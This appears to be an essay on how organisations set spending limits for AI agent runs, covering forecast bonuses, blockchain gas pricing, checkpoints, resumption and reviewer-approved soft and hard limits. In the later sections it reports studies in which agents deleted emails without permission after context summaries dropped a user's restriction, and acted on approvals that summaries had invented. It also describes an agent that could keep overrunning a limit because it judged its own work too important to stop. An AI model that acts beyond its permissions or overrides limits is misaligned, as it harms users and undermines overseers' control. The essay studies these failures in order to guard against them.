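Some companies have rewarded high AI use directly. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, and that companies saw costs rise without a similar rise in productivity. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard. These companies did not reward use through higher future limits, but if one of them now set limits from records of that period, it would be treating usage it had rewarded as a measure of need.

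Pooling the records of many operators weakens the ratchet. If 20 operators with equal numbers of runs share one average, an operator who wastes $2 per run raises that average by 10 cents and the limit by 50 cents. The limit would rise by $10 if it were based on that operator's runs alone. Wasting money then gains an operator very little unless the whole group agrees to do it. Reviewing limits less often also helps, because the operator has to pay for the waste for longer before the limit rises.

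An operator who uses extra tokens to keep a limit from being lowered will tend to use more just before a review. Another sign is that a team's average token use rises while other teams' use for the same task stays level. Either could have an innocent cause, such as a new model, so the reviewer would need to check whether the extra tokens improved the results.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

The Soviet Union tried a different remedy in 1971. Factory managers had gained from persuading planners that output would be low, because a low target made a bonus easier to earn. Under the reform, managers could choose their own target, and a more ambitious one earned a larger bonus if they met it. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analysed the bonus formula and suggested that it could also improve contractors' forecasts of project costs.

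For an agent run, the operator would forecast the cost, and the organisation would pay a bonus after the run. If the run costs no more than the forecast,

bonus = base − β × forecast + α × (forecast − cost)

and if it costs more,

bonus = base − β × forecast − γ × (cost − forecast)

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β and γ to be at least 30% above β.

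Suppose the base is $20, α is 10 cents, β is 20 cents and γ is 30 cents, and the operator knows the run will cost $40.

| Forecast | Bonus planned at the start | Adjustment afterwards | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $14 | −$3 | $11 |
| $40 | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| $60 | $8 | +$2 | $10 |
| $100 | $0 | +$6 | $6 |

An accurate forecast earns the operator the most. Each dollar of overestimate costs the operator 20 cents at the start and returns only 10 cents if it goes unspent, while each dollar of underestimate gains 20 cents at the start but costs 30 cents later. Operators still earn more by spending less. One who forecasts $40 and finishes for $35 gets $12.50, which is 50 cents more than for spending the full $40.

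If the operator is unsure of the cost, the best forecast is the amount that the run will stay within with probability

(γ − β) / (γ − α)

This is 50% with the figures above, so the operator should forecast the median. An operator who dislikes risk will forecast somewhat more. The organisation would have to raise γ to $10.10 per dollar of overrun to get a forecast that covers 99% of runs, and few operators would accept that.

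Half of all runs exceed the median, so the organisation should use the bonus only to get an honest forecast, then add a buffer based on its records. It must also let runs continue past the forecast to learn how far they overrun it.

Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) tested this type of scheme in an experiment where participants did a production task and helped set their own targets. Some worked under the truth-inducing scheme, and others under one that rewarded slack. When the superior knew how well the subordinate could perform, slack did not differ significantly between the schemes. When only the subordinate knew, there was significantly less slack under the truth-inducing scheme.

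This result suggests that the scheme would do little for routine agent tasks, because a reviewer can look up how much similar runs used. It could help with unfamiliar tasks if the operator knows something the reviewer doesn't, for example that the files are badly organized. However, it is often hard for anyone to predict how much an agent will use, and in those cases the operator may have no extra information to reveal.

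Weitzman's analysis also leaves out the ratchet effect. A Soviet manager who did noticeably well could still expect a harder plan later, although the reform delayed this by fixing the bonus rates for five years. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure. Atkinson (1985), in *Truth-inducing schemes in budgeting and resource allocation*, concluded that the Soviet plan produces the desired results only under demanding conditions.

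The bonus may also be too small to matter. In the example, forecasting $100 instead of $40 costs the operator $6. If the higher forecast leads to a higher limit, and losing a run would cost the operator $200, the operator breaks even when the higher limit lowers the chance of a cut-off by three percentage points.

Operators can game the scheme by making a run's usage fit its forecast, for example by skipping tests or fixing mistakes in a separate run charged to another budget. Many runs would then finish just under their forecasts, and repair work on the same tasks would increase soon afterwards. Finishing just under forecast is weak evidence of gaming by itself, because Weitzman expected the formula to make people work harder to meet their own targets.

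### Charging for the limit

An organisation can also charge operators for the limit they request, whether or not the run uses it. In the decision model, this raises h, the operator's cost per dollar of limit. In the worked example, a charge of 15 cents per dollar raises h from $0.05 to $0.20 and lowers the best fixed limit from about $104 to about $66. The lower limit stops about 3% of healthy runs, up from 1%.

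The lower limit is an improvement only if the operator had a poor reason for choosing $104. If the operator treats a cut-off as costing $200 when it costs $50, the charge corrects the mistake exactly. The charge is also right if each dollar of limit exposes other people to 15 cents of expected harm that the operator had ignored. But if $104 was the right limit, lowering it to $66 makes each run about $2 more expensive on average.

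The charge has to come out of the operator's own budget, or it will not affect the limits they set. If teams object to the expense, the organisation could return the money to them in equal shares, so only teams with above-average limits would lose money.

Blockchains are a natural place to compare charging for limits with charging for use. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. The sender of a transaction sets a limit on its "gas", a unit of computing work, and nobody can raise that limit while the transaction runs. On Ethereum, if the gas runs out, the network undoes the transaction's changes but keeps the fee.

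Ethereum charges only for the gas that a transaction uses. Its guide *Gas and fees* gives the example of a sender who allows 50,000 units for a simple payment that needs 21,000, and gets 29,000 back. Monad, a newer network, charges for the whole limit. According to Monad's *Gas Pricing*, the network fills each block before executing the transactions in it, so a sender who paid only for use could reserve a lot of space for almost nothing by setting a high limit.

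Category Labs' *Setting your Gas Limit on Monad* (2026) compares one week of transactions on Monad, Ethereum and Base, which, like Ethereum, charges for use. Transactions with larger limits count for more in the shares below.

| Network | What it charges for | Median share of limit unused | Average share unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monad | Limit | 25.4% | 32.5% |
| Ethereum | Use | 54.7% | 56.3% |
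| Base | Use | 98.6% | 86.1% |

The median ratio of gas limit to gas used was about 1.3 on Monad, 2.2 on Ethereum and 71 on Base. Only 0.58% of Monad's transactions failed because they ran out of gas, so the tighter limits caused few cut-offs.

The difference between Monad and Ethereum fits the prediction that people request less when they pay for the limit. But Base and Ethereum both charge for use, and they differ more than Ethereum and Monad do. The kinds of transactions and the software that people use must therefore matter a great deal too. Category Labs, which develops Monad, has an interest in showing that its fee rule works.

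Individual senders probably did little of the adjusting. A typical transaction on Monad costs about $0.0005, so few people would notice paying for unused gas. Developers of wallets and applications seem more likely to have responded, since their software usually picks the limit. The equivalent for agents would be to charge whoever sets the default limits.

Senders on a blockchain can also simulate a transaction just before submitting it, which an operator can't do for an agent. The simulation may be slightly out of date, because other transactions can change the result. Category Labs calculated how often a limit would be too low if the simulation was between about 0.4 and 12 seconds old. With 1% added to the estimate, 2.9% to 5.4% of transactions would fail, compared with 0.9% to 1.7% with 10% added.

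Buffers based on records of past transactions worked better than these uniform ones. Category Labs grouped transactions that called the same operation in the same program. If a group had at least 10 transactions in the previous six hours, the limit included the largest buffer that any of them had needed. Other transactions got a 5% buffer. This left 12% to 19% of the gas unused on Monad, compared with 33% to 34% for a uniform 50% buffer with a similar failure rate. The improvement was smaller on Base. When people are charged for the limit, they have a reason to reduce it, and they can use records to see where this is safe.

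### Networks that stopped charging or never started

Another network, Hedera, no longer charges for unused gas. It used to bill senders for at least 80% of their limit, so a sender whose transaction used 2 million units under a limit of 15 million paid for 12 million. *HIP-1249* (Thorn, 2026) announced the end of this rule, and a later update to *Pricing Smart Contracts* (Marquez, 2024) confirms the change. Hedera no longer needed to discourage high limits because it had found a way to control its load by measuring the work that transactions actually do.

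NEAR's software includes a penalty on unused gas, but the rate is zero, according to FastNear's *Gas Economics*. On Solana, senders can pay extra for priority, a fee that depends on the limit they request. Solana's *Fee Structure* warns that an unnecessarily high limit means paying for unused computing, but the default price for priority is also zero, so a sender who doesn't pay for priority has no such reason to keep the limit low.

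On Hedera, a high gas limit reserved scarce capacity, but a high token limit on an agent usually reserves nothing. A charge for agents' limits would therefore have to reflect the extra damage that a faulty run could do, and an organisation may have little idea how large that is. Operators with good reasons for a large buffer would then pay a charge based on a guess.

An operator can avoid part of the charge by dividing a task into many runs with small limits. This doesn't reduce the total that a fault can use up unless somebody checks the work between runs. The practice would appear in the records as chains of short runs on the same task, each starting as soon as the last one ends. If the charge applies only to some resources, operators may move work to the others, for instance from tokens to paid search tools.

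Some limits will stay high even if no one is trying to game the charge. Monad warns that MetaMask and other wallets set a very high limit when they can't estimate a transaction's needs, and on Monad the sender pays for the whole limit. Operators who don't change a default limit could overpay in the same way. If many runs with very different costs have exactly the same limit, an unchanged default is a more likely explanation than gaming.

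### A ceiling that someone else sets

Charging operators is an uncertain way to prevent harm that begins at a particular amount of spending. In the earlier example, a customer's system crashes once a looping agent has spent $60. A charge of 15 cents per dollar lowers the limit only to $66. A charge of about 24 cents would lower it to $58, but an operator who feared cut-offs more than expected would still choose a higher limit. If someone other than the operator sets a ceiling of $58, the operator can't pay to exceed it.

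Blockchains cap the limit on each transaction whether or not they charge for unused computing. Solana's *Compute Budget* gives a maximum of 1.4 million compute units per transaction. Category Labs' *Monad Initial Spec Proposal* sets a per-transaction maximum below the capacity of a block. Hedera kept its ceiling on each transaction when it stopped charging for unused gas.

A general ceiling does little to reduce padding below it, and operators may request the ceiling by default, as many supercomputer users do. A reviewer who can reject individual limits reduces padding more, as the experiments on company budgets found. For a routine task, the reviewer could compare the requested limit with one based on the records. If the task is unfamiliar, the reviewer could ask what loss would justify the request.

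Reviewers who take the blame for overspending but not for unfinished work will set limits too low, and those with too many requests to read may approve everything. An organisation could measure both problems by recording how many healthy runs the approved limits stop and how often reviewers change a request.

Operators will also learn the reviewer's habits. If the reviewer always cuts requests by a fifth, an operator who wants $60 will ask for $75. The approved limits will then be a nearly constant fraction of the requests. If only limits above $50 need approval, a cluster of requests for $49 suggests operators are avoiding the review.

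### A reserve for second attempts

Operators set high fixed limits partly because each limit has to include a margin for bad luck, which most runs never need. A group of runs can share that margin if the organisation keeps a reserve and releases money from it only after a run has stopped. The limit still can't rise during a run, but the operator can apply for another attempt with a higher one.

Suppose an organisation has 40 tasks like the one in the worked example, with harm thresholds well above $104. With a fixed limit of $104 each, it authorises $4,160. If allowing a second attempt reduces the cost of a cut-off from $200 to $50, the best limit for the first attempt falls to about $66, and the 40 limits total $2,640. A reserve of $416 would pay for four second attempts at $104 each, bringing the total authorised to $3,056.

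On average, about one of the 40 runs would be healthy but need more than $66, and the chance of more than four such runs is less than 1%. A task that needs more than $104 would fail under either arrangement. The organisation therefore authorises about a quarter less money and completes nearly the same work, though it pays for some of that work twice.

The person who controls the reserve should not approve every request. If one run in twenty is faulty overall, about two thirds of the runs that stop at $66 are, and a second attempt may repeat the fault. Because the run has stopped, there is time to read its log before deciding.

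A reserve can also become a soft budget constraint. If the organisation refills it whenever it runs out, operators can always expect another attempt, and total use has no limit. The organisation should therefore fix the reserve's size for a set period, such as a quarter.

Operators may then rush to use what is left before the period ends. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) found that the one US federal agency that could carry unused money for computing projects into the next year had no year-end spike in that spending or drop in the projects' quality. This is weak evidence, since the agency may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, letting an unused reserve carry over removes an obvious reason to waste it, and the organisation can cap the amount that builds up.

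An operator could exploit the reserve by requesting a very low limit, to look thrifty or avoid a charge, and relying on the second attempt. The same few operators would then draw on the reserve repeatedly, and their first runs would stop far more often than expected from the records. Charging operators for the wasted first attempt would discourage this, but it would also penalize those who were honest but unlucky. The waste is largest when the second attempt has to start over.

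## Can stopping be made cheap enough that padding is unnecessary?

A second attempt costs much less if it can continue from saved work. This lowers K, the cost of a cut-off, and so lowers the best fixed limit. In the worked example, K was $200 and the best limit was about $104. If K falls to $20, the best limit falls to about $47, even though it still can't be raised mid-run. This limit is below the $60 at which a looping agent crashes the customer's system. It stops 6% of healthy runs instead of 1%, but the operator's expected cost falls from about $7 to $3.60 per run. The operator could therefore spend up to about $3.50 per run on making stops cheaper and still save money.

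A smaller reduction in K might not be enough. In the example, the highest safe limit was $58, and the operator prefers a limit that low only once K is below about $34. For the least predictable of the earlier tasks, with a median cost of $15, cutting K to $20 lowers the best limit from $137 to about $60, still slightly too high. Cheap stops also won't deter operators who choose the maximum because a high limit costs them nothing.

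No known study has measured whether operators lower their limits when stops become less disruptive. The closest evidence comes from the scientist at NERSC who asked for extra supercomputer time partly because they lacked a good way to deal with failed jobs.

### What a clean stop requires

Some software discards nearly everything at the limit. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes runs that hit their turn limit after apparently completing some work. The developer could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result. The LangChain user in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* wanted to stop the agent just before its limit to avoid the same kind of loss.

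The basic remedy is a checkpoint, a saved state from which work can resume. It has to include the files as well as the conversation. Anthropic warns that its agent toolkit saves the conversation but not the files, which have to be saved with a separate feature. Artificial Analysis' *Caching and Resumption* describes a toolkit that saves both when a run reaches its turn limit. Saving can also fail unnoticed. By default, the evaluation software of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, continues after a failed save, so a run can finish with no usable checkpoint.

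An agent also needs some money to finish tidily. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a run stopped without any record leaves the next run to start from the same place with the same budget, so a task that needs more than one budget never finishes. Granting an extra turn for a summary would solve this, but the true limit would then be the stated limit plus the cost of a summary. The paper instead divides the stated limit W into money for work and a reserve r for winding down:

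(W − r) + r = W

If the final turn hangs or fails, it costs at most the reserve. In the worked example, reserving $4 of the $47 limit stops ordinary work at $43, which interrupts about 7% of healthy runs instead of 6%. The money has to be set aside beforehand, because software may block a paid summary once the budget runs out. Docker, for example, skips any summary that a model would have to write.

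A warning lets the agent choose what to finish. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the model sees as it works, so that it can report its findings before they run out. The company suggests starting with a budget that covers 99% of past tasks. However, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrapped up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in. A budget warning might have the same effect on some models.

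If the task is a question, the agent can also return a partial answer. If the agent hasn't proposed an answer by the time its remaining tokens fall below a set share of the budget, the search method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) makes it answer from the evidence it has.

### One task, stopped and resumed

Suppose an agent has to move 12,000 customer records to a new system. Preparation costs $3 and each batch of 1,000 records costs $4, so the whole job needs $51. The limit is $47, including a $4 reserve.

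1. After each batch, the software saves the conversation, the working files and a list of the records moved.
2. At $35, it warns the agent that there is money for two more batches. The agent drops an optional tidy-up of old addresses.
3. At $43, with 10,000 records moved, the software refuses to start another batch. The agent spends $2 of the reserve on checking the last batch and writing a note for its successor, and the run ends at $45.
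4. Staff begin using the 10,000 records in the new system.
5. A reviewer compares the agent's note with the new system's own record count, then approves a new run with a limit of $15.
6. The new run spends $3 on reading the note and files, and $8 on the last two batches.

The total is $56, which is $5 more than an uninterrupted run. If the reviewer's time and the delay cost another $15, the cut-off has cost $20. Without a record of what had moved, the operator would have had to search for the missing records or start again, which might have created 10,000 duplicates.

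The $3 for reading is easy to underestimate. Cached text is cheaper to reuse, but Anthropic keeps it for only five minutes by default for API customers. A careful review will usually take longer, so the customer pays full price for whatever history the new run reads. Customers can extend the period to an hour for a higher initial charge.

### What the new run doesn't know

Interrupted agents solve fewer tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent program on 200 programming tasks, once without interruption and once with a switch to another unfinished task in the same project. The switch lowered the success rate by 11.5% on average, even though the code was still there when the agent returned. The other task may have confused the agents, so a pause alone might do less harm. In one agent program, a tool that kept a record of each task's state raised success after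 a switch by 5.5% to 15.5%.

A gap of that size could undo the benefit of cheap stops. If resuming made 11.5% of runs fail, and each failure cost the full $200, the average cost of a cut-off would rise from $20 to $43. The best limit would then be about $63, which is above the harm threshold again.

Good notes save a lot of repeated work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), agents took over interrupted programming tasks with the files alone or with a record of what the previous agent had done. In repeated trials, the record reduced the median number of steps and other logged events by 43% to 59%. It also increased the number of tasks solved, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent.

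But a summary can leave out the user's restrictions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing while it had the full conversation. After software replaced the conversation with a summary, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the restriction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the restriction when work resumed reduced the 30 to 13. In the wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of restrictions on average. A separate tool that copied restrictions from the conversation and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90%.

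Summaries can also include permissions that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found false approvals in 0.1% of one small model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. Some treated a withdrawn approval as still valid. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. These errors are rare, but the new run should take its permissions from the original record, not from the previous run's summary.

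Restoring a checkpoint does not undo anything the agent did in the outside world. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent restored to a point before a completed action repeated it in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without a restore. Banks can normally recognise a repeated request by its unique reference number, but this may not help because the agent can generate a new number the second time. The researchers also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks.

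Frameworks also differ in whether they rerun completed work. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five and found that CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repetition after an ordinary pause but not after a crash, so an operator needs to know which one a budget stop resembles. When several processes resumed the same paused step at once, the action it controlled usually ran once per process. Two managers who both approve the same request could therefore trigger two payments.

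AWS therefore advises developers to make steps safe to repeat before they add checkpoints. For the customer records, this could mean checking whether a record exists before writing it.

### Stopping earlier can work as well as extending

When a supercomputer job that saves its work at intervals hits its time limit, it loses whatever it has done since the last save. *An Autonomy Loop for Dynamic HPC Job Time Limit Adjustment* (Jakobsche, Simsek and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts when a running job will next save and adjusts its time limit. The software can cancel the job right after the last save that fits within the limit, or extend the limit until the next save. A hybrid policy extends a job only if that delays no other job, and otherwise cancels it early.

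They tested these policies with 773 jobs from the records of Marconi, an Italian supercomputer. The test jobs kept their original sizes but ran for one minute per original hour and did no real computing. The 109 jobs that had run into the 24-hour maximum saved every seven minutes, so each made its last save at minute 21 and lost the final three minutes.

| Policy | Reduction in lost work | Saves completed | Change in total computing time | Change in average wait, weighted by job size |
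|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, no adjustment | – | 327 | – | – |
| Cancel early | 95.1% | 327 | −1.3% | −1.6% |
| Extend | 94.8% | 436 | +1.7% | +1.5% |
| Hybrid | 95.0% | 374 | about 0 | −1.0% |

Cancelling early prevented as much lost work as extending did, without raising any limit. Extending did let each of the 109 jobs complete one more save, but the same number of jobs, 556, finished under every policy.

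The 95% depends partly on the set-up. With a save every eight minutes, the last one would have come at minute 24, leaving almost nothing to rescue. The remaining 5% is about what one would expect from software that checked the queue every 20 seconds. The method also relied on regular, accurately reported saves. An agent's steps are less regular, and an agent stuck in a loop can save its state as regularly as one that is making progress, so a recent checkpoint is a poor reason to increase its budget.

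For an agent, the equivalent of early cancellation is refusing to start a step that might exceed the remaining budget. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives the example of a support request with a budget of 2 cents. The first reply costs 1 cent. A second could cost up to 1.46 cents, which is more than the 1 cent left, so the software stops with one complete reply. For the customer records, the same check would prevent the agent from starting a $4 batch with $3 left.

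### When a chain of runs is an increase by another name

The main objection is that a new run with a new limit may be no different from a top-up. An agent that stops at $47 and resumes from its checkpoint three times, with another $47 each time, can spend $188 without any run exceeding its limit.

Some products work much like this. ZenSearch's *Cost & Auto-Resume* describes agents that return a partial answer and save a checkpoint when they reach a limit. Clicking "Continue" gives the run a fresh allowance. Scheduled runs resume without a click, typically up to three times, so a $10 limit can become $40 without anyone approving the increase. An operator should compare the harm threshold with that $40, which is the real fixed limit.

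Other products allow longer chains of resumed runs because their counters restart. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, a resumed session's reported total includes earlier spending, but the cap applies only to the latest call. The company's guide suggests resuming a run that hit its cap "with a higher limit". Docker also starts a new budget with each new session. GitHub records total use across resumptions, which gives a developer the figures needed to enforce a total, and asks the user to decide what to do when the allowance runs out.

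Checkpoints can make it harder for the operator to refuse more money. Suppose a finished task is worth $60, and the agent has spent $47 and needs $30 more. If the work is lost, starting over would cost $77, so the operator gives up. If the work is saved, another $30 buys a $60 result, so the operator continues and pays $77 in all for something worth $60. The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model has the same incentive to continue.

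Partial results have the opposite effect. If the unfinished work is already worth $40, and finishing it would add only $20 of value at a cost of another $30, the operator can stop without losing much. Dividing a task into parts that are useful on their own therefore helps operators stick to a budget more than saving the agent's state does.

Four conditions keep a chain of runs from becoming a series of top-ups. One is that nothing continues after a stop until a person acts. Bernstein, a program that supervises agents, does this for crashes. After repeated failures, it parks the session and blocks further starts until an operator resumes it.

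Someone then has to review the work so far, using logs and outcomes rather than the agent's own account. Repeated actions or a count that has stopped rising suggest a fault.

A cumulative total must also cover the whole chain of runs. If the task has a $100 ceiling and one run ends at $45, all later runs share at most $55. The total should include charges that are still uncertain, because a provider may bill for an interrupted call. OpenAI's example keeps the money for such a call reserved and ends the run. The total must also be tied to the task rather than the session. Anthropic says that giving a fresh session the key results is often more reliable than moving the old transcript, but the software may then fail to link the two runs.

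The total has to stay below the harm threshold only if damage accumulates from one run to the next. A server that recovers between runs can withstand another $47 of requests. But if each run adds data to a disk, the disk is already partly full when the second run starts, so the whole chain has to stay below $60.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse, and should sometimes do so. The evidence on repeated approvals suggests that a reviewer who only has to click a button would start approving out of habit.

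A pause can meet these conditions too. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) gives a research agent a 10-cent cap. The agent pauses at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before writing anything. Avilla then raises the cap to $5 mid-run, and the agent finishes at $1.83, about 18 times the original cap. If a reviewer had read the log first and a fixed total had applied, this increase would have differed little in practice from starting a new run. Ending the run mainly makes refusing more budget the default, since someone has to prepare and justify the next run.

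### A soft limit below a hard one

An organisation can keep a fixed maximum and still allow some flexibility by setting two limits. When a run reaches the soft limit, a reviewer decides whether it can continue. No run can pass the hard limit, which is no higher than the highest safe limit.

The right distance between them depends on what the agent does while it waits. Suppose the hard limit is $58 and winding down can cost $4. If the agent keeps working at $1 a minute and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to respond, the soft limit must be at or below

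$58 − $4 − $15 = $39

If the agent pauses instead, the soft limit can be higher, which reduces the reviewer's workload. With the fault rate used earlier, a soft limit of $26 would send 211 of every 1,000 runs to a reviewer, and about a quarter of those would be faulty. A limit of $47 would send 107, about half of them faulty. Reviewers would have more reason to examine each request, but each faulty run would cost $21 more before it paused.

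The advisory limit and the enforced limit have to cover the same work. Anthropic recommends combining its advisory countdown with an enforced cap on tokens. But the countdown covers everything the agent does in response to a message, while the cap applies separately to each model request. An agent that makes 200 requests can stay below the cap every time and still far exceed the advisory budget, so the operator also needs a hard limit on total tokens.

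Operators may pad the soft limit to avoid reviews, but that would do less harm than padding a single fixed limit, as long as someone else sets the hard limit.

### When stopping midway is dangerous

For some tasks, stopping partway can cause harm. An agent might turn off a firewall to install an update and reach its limit before turning it back on. It might cancel a patient's old appointment without booking the new one, or change only half of the passwords that two systems share. A checkpoint doesn't protect anyone in the meantime, because the firewall stays off while the reviewer reads the log.

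Checking the limit between steps prevents only part of this. Docker doesn't interrupt a tool that is already running, but it can stop the run after one command disables the firewall and before another restores it. Anthropic's advisory budget allows the model to overrun if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. That can be sensible for a soft limit, but if a hard limit had the same exception, a confused agent could keep going for as long as it judged its work too important to interrupt.

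A safer approach is to treat the dangerous sequence as one step and reserve its full cost before it begins. If disabling the firewall, updating it and restoring it can cost $6, the software should not start the sequence with $5 left. The most that one step can cost is then $6, so with a harm threshold of $60, the highest safe limit falls from $58 to $54 unless the software reserves the money within the limit.

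Operators can also make recovery independent of the agent's budget. An ordinary program could turn the firewall back on after ten minutes, whatever happens to the run, without using any tokens. A database can hold back a set of changes until all of them are ready, and discard them if the run ends first.

Neither method works for every task. If a sequence can cost $70, can't safely stop partway, and can do unacceptable damage after spending $60 if something goes wrong, no spending limit can prevent both an unsafe stop and that damage. A person would have to supervise the sequence, or the operator would have to redesign it to include a safe stopping point.
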